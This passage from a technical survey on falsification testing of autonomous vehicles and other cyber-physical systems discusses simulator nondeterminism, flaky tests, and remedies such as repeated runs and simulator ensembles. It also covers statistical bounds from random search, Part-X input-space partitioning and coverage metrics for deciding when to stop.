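| BeamNG, built-in driver alone on a one-lane road | 0.9 | – | – | – |

The researchers measured these rates after fixing the random seeds they could control and making the simulators advance in synchronised steps. Other vehicles and a richer scene seem to make the results much less consistent, since the same BeamNG driver was almost perfectly consistent on an empty road.

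The highest rates come from a set-up without a perception network, so the simulator must cause much of the variation, though a network can amplify it. Transfuser and Pylot drove in the same simulator, and Transfuser's lane-keeping verdict changed far more often. Amini and colleagues suggest that a single network reacts to tiny differences between images, while Pylot's conventional controller smooths out some of the errors.

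Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a similar problem with a newer version of Transfuser. They ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each, and in 96 of them (44%) the number of violations varied. This number can vary without the verdict changing, for example when one run has one collision and another has two. It varied most for the requirements to avoid hitting other vehicles and to avoid driving much slower than the surrounding traffic.

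In one of Osikowicz and colleagues' scenarios, a car cuts in from the next lane. In one run it accelerated past the tested car before cutting in, and the severe collision ended the trip. In another it was still behind when it cut in, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision and finished the route. Runs usually began to differ within the first few observations, so the variation probably comes mainly from how CARLA sets up a scene. Osikowicz and colleagues list other possible causes, including parallel tasks that finish in a different order and rounding errors that grow over time. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator that they tested with a simple lidar-based driver, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied between runs.

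Sometimes the randomness is part of the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studied a robot arm whose controller takes camera images and a written instruction, and generates the arm's movements from random noise. Runs would differ even in a perfectly repeatable simulator unless the tester also fixed the noise.

### How the noise affects each method

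Amini and colleagues tested only random search, so the effects described below for the other methods are inferences from how the algorithms work, not measurements.

Noise can't misdirect random search, but the search can still return a failure that is hard to reproduce. If one run in 1,000 fails by a fluke, a search with 1,500 simulations has a 78% chance of including at least one such failure, and a tool that stops at the first negative score may return it.

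Simulated annealing has a particular weakness because it compares every proposal with the stored score of the current input. Suppose that input usually scores 6 but happened to score 1 when the search simulated it. A proposal that scores 4 is better than the input's usual score, but it looks worse by 3, and at β = 1 the walk accepts it only 5% of the time. One unusually low score can therefore keep the walk at the same input for a long time. Simulating the current input again every few steps would fix this, but would require extra runs.

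A genetic algorithm that copies its best input into each new generation has the same problem, because an input with one lucky score can stay at the top and keep producing children. CMA-ES is less sensitive to a single misleading score because it averages several good inputs.

Bayesian optimisation can account for noise through the term σ² in its formulas. Suppose the model initially predicts an average score of 0 ± 10 for some input, and repeated runs of that input vary with a standard deviation of 5. If one run scores 4, the model predicts an average score of 3.2 ± 4.5. If four runs average 4, it predicts 3.8 ± 2.4. A model without the noise term would treat the single score of 4 as exact and fit its predictions to it.

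The noise term assumes that scores vary in a bell curve around an average, but a car that either detects a pedestrian or doesn't can produce two separate groups of scores. If an input scores +8 in nine runs out of ten and −24 in the tenth, its average is +4.8. A search for the lowest average score would rank this input as fairly safe, although it fails 10% of the time. For such systems, modeling the probability of failure makes more sense than modeling the average score.

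SimFusion may be affected too. Its training data contains one run of each scenario in each simulator. If a scenario sometimes passes and sometimes fails in CARLA, its "agree" or "disagree" label depends partly on chance, and the classifier is trained on that random variation as though it were a difference between the simulators.

### Repeated runs and other remedies

Many testers have discarded flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), there were very few other remedies. But discarding flaky tests can remove the most interesting ones, because a scenario that sometimes ends in a crash is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Amini and colleagues watched recordings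 of 40 flaky tests and found that the simulation broke the laws of physics in only one, where the streets disappeared from under the car.

An alternative is to run every test several times and keep the lowest score. With ten runs per test, Amini and colleagues found 66 tests in which Pylot came too close to another vehicle, compared with 19 when they ran each test once. But the repeated runs used ten times as many simulations. At the single-run rate, 10,000 different tests run once each would reveal about 190 failures, so if the aim is to find a failure, it is better to use those simulations on new inputs.

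Repetition is more useful for checking failures after the search has found them. Rerunning the 19 failing tests ten times each would take 190 simulations, compared with 9,000 for rerunning all 1,000 tests nine more times. However, rerunning only the failing tests misses inputs that can fail but happened to pass the first time. Even ten runs may not reproduce a failure, since an input that fails a quarter of the time passes all ten about 6% of the time.

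A search can also decide during testing which inputs to run again. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the scene settings and the first score whether a test's score would vary between runs. For Pylot, a search that repeated only the tests the classifiers flagged used 3,631 simulations, compared with 10,000 for running every test ten times. The lowest scores it found were better than those from single runs but not as good as those from repeating every test.

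Another option is to run the same scenario in two simulators and trust the results more when they match. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a framework based on this idea. The approach probably works best when both simulators are realistic. SimFusion's less precise simulator missed most of the failures in the precise one, so requiring agreement would have discarded many of the failures that a tester wants to find.

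Valle and colleagues make failures easier to reproduce by shortening the inputs that cause them. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing input, reruns what is left and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. One rerun isn't enough to tell whether a flaky system still fails, so their method compares the results of repeated runs statistically. The shortened inputs often failed more reliably than the originals, probably because the removed parts had given the runs more chances to diverge before the failure.

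Before starting a search, a tester can measure how often the verdict changes when the same scenario is rerun. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes per run. If the verdicts hardly ever change, the tester can treat the simulator as repeatable. If they change often, published comparisons of search methods on that simulator also need rechecking, because some of the failures they count may not recur.

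## What a found failure and an empty search each show

A falsification search ends when it finds a counterexample or runs out of simulations. A counterexample proves only that the simulated system fails on that input. An empty search does not by itself prove that no failing input exists, and how strongly it suggests this depends on how the search chose its inputs.

### What a counterexample proves

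A counterexample proves that the simulated system breaks the requirement as written. If the simulator is repeatable, anyone can confirm this by running the input again. A failure in a surrogate model counts as a counterexample only if the system under test fails on the same input. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which describes the FlexiFal tool, tested a method that searches a neural-network copy of the system. On one benchmark, the method had to discard up to nine false alarms before it found a real failure.

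The written requirement may not express what its author cares about. *Part-X* tests whether a simulated F-16 stays above the ground when its recovery starts at various altitudes. From 2,338.4 feet, the worst run found scored −0.04, which puts the aircraft about a centimetre underground. This violates "altitude above 0", but the model is simplified, so a centimetre either way is little evidence of how a real aircraft would behave. An engineer would probably learn more by requiring a safety margin of, say, 100 feet.

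### Impossible inputs and unavoidable crashes

A counterexample also doesn't show that its input could occur in practice. Some searches therefore include realism in the score, as with the rules against pressing both pedals described earlier. Corso and colleagues mention a similar method for driving tests, which penalises scenarios in which other road users break traffic laws.

Other failures are realistic, but no controller could prevent them. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking can't prevent the collision. A tester can remove such cases with a calculation like this one. The perfect-perception test of Dreossi and colleagues isn't enough to identify them, because a crash that still happens with perfect perception could be the controller's fault.

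Filters can also remove too much. Dynasto's rule against unsafe cut-ins makes sense when the aim is to find faults in the tested car, but real drivers cut in like this, and a careful car might avoid some of the resulting crashes.

### How often simulated failures recur

The most direct check is to repeat the test with the real machine. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did this on a test track with a car running Baidu's Apollo. The researchers picked two scenarios that had failed in simulation and ran them eight times in total. Five runs broke the safety requirement. In one, the car braked for a hesitating pedestrian dummy, repeatedly inched forward and finally hit it.

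Scenarios that were clearly safe in simulation produced no violations on the track, and marginally safe ones produced one, so the simulator's ranking of the scenarios seems useful. But with only eight runs, the true recurrence rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and two scenarios are too few to represent simulated failures in general.

The distances matched less well. In one scenario, the car stayed 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres across track runs of the same test. A robustness score of a metre or two therefore can't be read as a real safety margin for this car.

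Track tests are slow, so testers often use a second simulator instead. The results depend heavily on which simulators they compare. In the SimFusion study, fewer than one in ten failures from the less precise simulators recurred in the more precise ones. Such failures waste effort, but Sorokin and colleagues consider it more serious when a failure appears only in the more precise simulator, because it goes unnoticed if the tester never runs that test there.

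*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used. This removes failures caused by a quirk of one simulator but may also discard real ones, and it can't catch an error that all three share. Song, Nouri and colleagues surveyed the car maker's staff, who rated the question of how to validate simulators 4.2 out of 5, just below the two top-rated questions.

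### When the search finds nothing

Some descriptions of the field treat an empty search as a sign of safety. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a system as safe if a finite exploration finds no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is low enough. Corso and colleagues require "adequate exploration", which leaves open how much is adequate. *Towards assurance case evidence generation* (2021), by contrast, notes that ordinary falsification guarantees nothing if the budget runs out before it finds a failure. This limits its use in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

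AT1 shows why caution is necessary: 15,000 random simulations found no failure, yet GLLMPro found one on its first attempt.

### The bound for random search

An empty random search does limit how common failures can be. In the random-hit formula given earlier, N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for the failing share p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

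If more than 0.2% of inputs led to failure, a search of 1,500 simulations would have found a failure at least 95% of the time.

Corso and colleagues give a different bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr[failing share ≥ p] ≤ 2e^(−2Np²).

Hoeffding's inequality works for any number of observed failures, but it is much looser when there are none.

| Random simulations without a failure | Exact 95% bound | Hoeffding bound |
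|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 14% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| 250,000 | 0.0012% | 0.27% |

More passing random simulations lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but never to zero. When the F-16 started from 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations all passed, but Part-X found failures in 4 of its 50 runs. The bound was still correct, because it allowed for a failure rate of up to about 1 in 80,000.

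The bound also applies only to the input format that the search used, because the share of inputs that fail can differ greatly between formats, as it does for AT51. The inputs must also be fresh, because engineers who fix a failure and rerun the same 1,500 inputs until they all pass have fitted the design to those inputs, and the bound no longer holds.

### Why guided searches don't get this bound

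The formula multiplies the chances of passing, which is valid only if the draws are independent. An annealing walk stuck in a local minimum can run a thousand simulations on nearly identical inputs, which together reveal little more than one simulation would. Genetic algorithms and CMA-ES also concentrate their samples, and Bayesian optimisation avoids regions where its model predicts high scores. If the model is wrong about one of those regions, the search may never sample it.

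The bound can be far too low for a guided search. ForeSee, for example, found no input that violates the five-car requirement CC2. After 1,500 simulations without a failure, the formula would put the share of failing inputs below 0.2%, but the random search results suggest it is about 8%.

A guided search may still be better than random search at finding failures, so an engineer can reasonably be more confident when it finds none, but it is hard to say how much more. Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*, propose a confidence measure based on robustness and report that it can distinguish between requirements. That could help an engineer decide which requirement to test further, but ranking requirements does not bound the share of inputs that fail.

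A simpler option is to reserve part of the budget for random inputs. If a search with a budget of 1,500 inputs alternates between guided and random ones, the 750 random inputs support a bound of 0.4%, regardless of how the guided inputs are chosen.

### A share of inputs is not a probability on the road

Even a valid bound on the share of allowed inputs that fail doesn't measure how often drivers will cause a failure, because drivers don't choose pedal positions uniformly from the allowed range. Suppose 0.1% of inputs fail. Drivers may almost never produce them if they all involve flooring both pedals, but may produce them every day if they resemble an ordinary motorway merge. The share also depends on an arbitrary choice of input range, since doubling the allowed range of the brake adds new inputs and changes the percentage without changing the car.

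To bound the probability of failure on the road, the tester has to draw inputs from a model of real driving, and then the same formula applies. If 1,500 draws all pass, the failure probability is below 0.2% per trip, provided the simulator and the driving model are both accurate. This is a weak result because it still allows about one failure in every 500 trips. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million passing simulations.

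Importance sampling, described at the beginning, can reduce this number. It weights each result by

(how probable the input is in reality) / (how probable the sampler made it).

An ordinary annealing or Bayesian search doesn't provide the second probability, so its runs can't simply be reweighted in this way.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes models for the probability of failure per scenario. It describes three open questions: when to stop testing, how to estimate the remaining risk, and how simulator fidelity affects safety claims. It also finds that neither testing selected scenarios nor driving large numbers of miles is always better.

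### Part-X: dividing the input space

Part-X tries to combine a guided search with an estimate of how much of the input space fails. It works like this, with the settings from the 2026 competition:

1. Start with the whole input space as one undecided part.
2. Spread at least 20 simulations over each undecided part and fit a Gaussian process to the scores there. Then use expected improvement to choose 20 more.
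3. Use each model to estimate the lowest and highest plausible scores in its part, by checking predictions at thousands of points. This needs no simulations.
4. If even the highest plausible score is negative, classify the part as violating. If even the lowest is positive, classify it as satisfying. Otherwise, cut the part in half along a randomly chosen dimension.
5. Spend another 50 simulations on the classified parts, with more going to those where the model sees a greater chance of failure. If the new results contradict a classification, make the part undecided again.
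6. Return to step 2 until every part is classified or too small to cut, or until 2,000 simulations are used up.

Separate local models can handle jumps in the score better than one global model, because splitting the input space at a jump gives each side its own model.

The developers tried two ways of estimating the failing volume. The first adds up the violating and undecided parts, so it counts a whole undecided part even if only a corner of it fails. On one mathematical test function, this estimate was about four times the correct volume. The second uses the local models to predict where the score is negative inside each part, and its estimate for the same function was within 1% of the correct volume.

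Part-X also worked well on the F-16. From 2,300 feet, it estimated a failing share of 0.0687%, compared with 0.0679% from random sampling with the same total number of simulations. Its 95% interval, 0.0671% to 0.0702%, was about an eighth as wide as the one from random sampling. From 2,350 feet, neither method found a failure, and the Part-X interval included zero. The developers leave the engineer to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or continue sampling.

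These intervals come from 50 repeated runs, so they mainly reflect how much the estimates vary between runs. If all the local models make the same mistake, the interval can be narrow and wrong. The theory also assumes the score is smooth within each region and that the settings of the Gaussian processes are known. All the published tests used inputs of only two or three numbers, and the developers left larger inputs to future work.

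### Checking the competition's bounds

Khandait and colleagues report Part-X bounds for most of the 2026 competition's requirements. For free-form inputs, the bounds put the share that fails between 0% and 0.07% for AT1, and between about 9% and 29% for AT6b. In the same report, random search needed 251 simulations on AT6b, although it should need only about a dozen on average to find a failure if 9% of inputs fail.

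| Requirement and format | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Estimate from random search |
|---|---|---|
| AT1, free-form | 0–0.07% | probably below 0.02% |
| AT2, free-form | 9–18% | 13% |
| AT52, free-form | 18–90% | 24% |
| AT6a, free-form | 12–25% | 1.3% |
| AT6b, free-form | 9–29% | 0.4% |
| AT6b, fixed | 3–20% | 0.2% |
| AT51, fixed | 22–59% | 5% |
| AT52, fixed | 0–0% | 1.3% |
| CCx, fixed | 0–0% | 0.07% |

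Part-X and random search agree on AT1, AT2 and the free-form version of AT52. On AT6b, Part-X's lower bound on the share of failing inputs is more than ten times the highest share that fits the random search results, and bad luck can't explain the difference. Half of the random searches needed about 189 simulations or more to find a failure. If 9% of inputs failed, a random search would go that long without finding one less than once in ten million attempts.

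Differences between the teams' free-form input formats may explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because Part-X needed an average of 212 simulations to find its first failure on AT6b. If 9% of its own inputs had failed, its first 20 simulations would usually have included a failure.

The budget of 2,000 simulations may also be too small. Each new undecided part uses at least 20, so the budget covers at most about 100 parts. The transmission format described at the beginning has ten numbers, and cutting every dimension once would produce 1,024 parts. Most local models would then have to cover large regions with little data.

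The shape of the score could also matter. On AT6b, gentle driving produces small positive scores, while hard acceleration produces scores in the hundreds or thousands. A smooth model fitted to both could easily predict slightly negative scores where every run passes. The two methods agree on AT2, which involves only one signal and has no such mismatch in scale.

The way Part-X counts failing volume might contribute too. It can count places where the predicted score is negative, or places where the model's uncertainty leaves a negative score possible. The choice made no difference on the small problems in the original tests, but it could make a large one when the models are uncertain. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse the bounds in depth, and their report doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

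Underestimates of the failing share are more worrying for safety. In the fixed format, Part-X reported a failing share of exactly zero for AT52 and CCx, even though it had found failures of both in all ten runs. It also reported zero for CC4, where it found no failure, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found failures of CC4 in eight of ten runs. An engineer might therefore mistake Part-X's result for good evidence of safety.

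A tester can check a large estimate of the failure rate by simulating only 100 uniformly random inputs in the same format. If 9% of inputs fail, the chance that all 100 pass is less than 1 in 10,000. A tester cannot check an estimate of zero with so few simulations.

### Coverage and when to stop

Coverage metrics measure how well the simulated inputs fill the space, without using the scores. Corso and colleagues describe two that researchers have used in safety testing.

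Dispersion is the greatest distance from any allowed input to the nearest simulated one, which is also the radius of the largest ball, centered on an allowed input, with no simulated inputs inside it. Suppose the input is a single throttle value between 0 and 100, and a search has simulated 10, 30 and 90. The input farthest from any of these is 60, so the dispersion is 30. Simulating 60 next would reduce it to 15.

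Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the inputs are spread. It is the largest difference, across all regions, between the fraction of simulations inside a region and the fraction of the space that region occupies. In the example, the stretch from 10 to 30 contains two thirds of the simulations but only a fifth of the range, a difference of 0.47. Subtracting this from 1 gives a coverage of 0.53.

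Either measure can reveal that a guided search explored only a small part of the input space, which the number of simulations can't show. But good coverage doesn't rule out a failure between two simulated inputs. Ruling one out requires a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the dispersion is r, and every simulated score is above L × r, then no input can fail. A closed-box search can't establish L, and no such L exists if a gear change makes the score jump.

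Searching until coverage is close to 1 is impractical for long inputs. A grid with five values for each of ten numbers has almost 10 million points, and 1,500 simulations can visit at most 0.015% of them.

Another rule is to stop when each new simulation adds very little coverage. Researchers proposed it for measuring coverage of the system's states, because many states may be unreachable and full coverage would then be impossible. The rule could end a search over a grid of 10 million inputs almost immediately, because even the first simulations would each add almost nothing.

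Covering the input space evenly also leaves fewer simulations for finding failures. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification* (2017) points out that most of the space usually contains correct behaviour, so an even search uses most of its simulations on runs that pass. A tester who wants both coverage and failures can run a guided search first and use the rest of the budget on random inputs. The tester should decide in advance how small the share of failing inputs has to be. For a target of 0.1%, about 3,000 random simulations must run without a failure.
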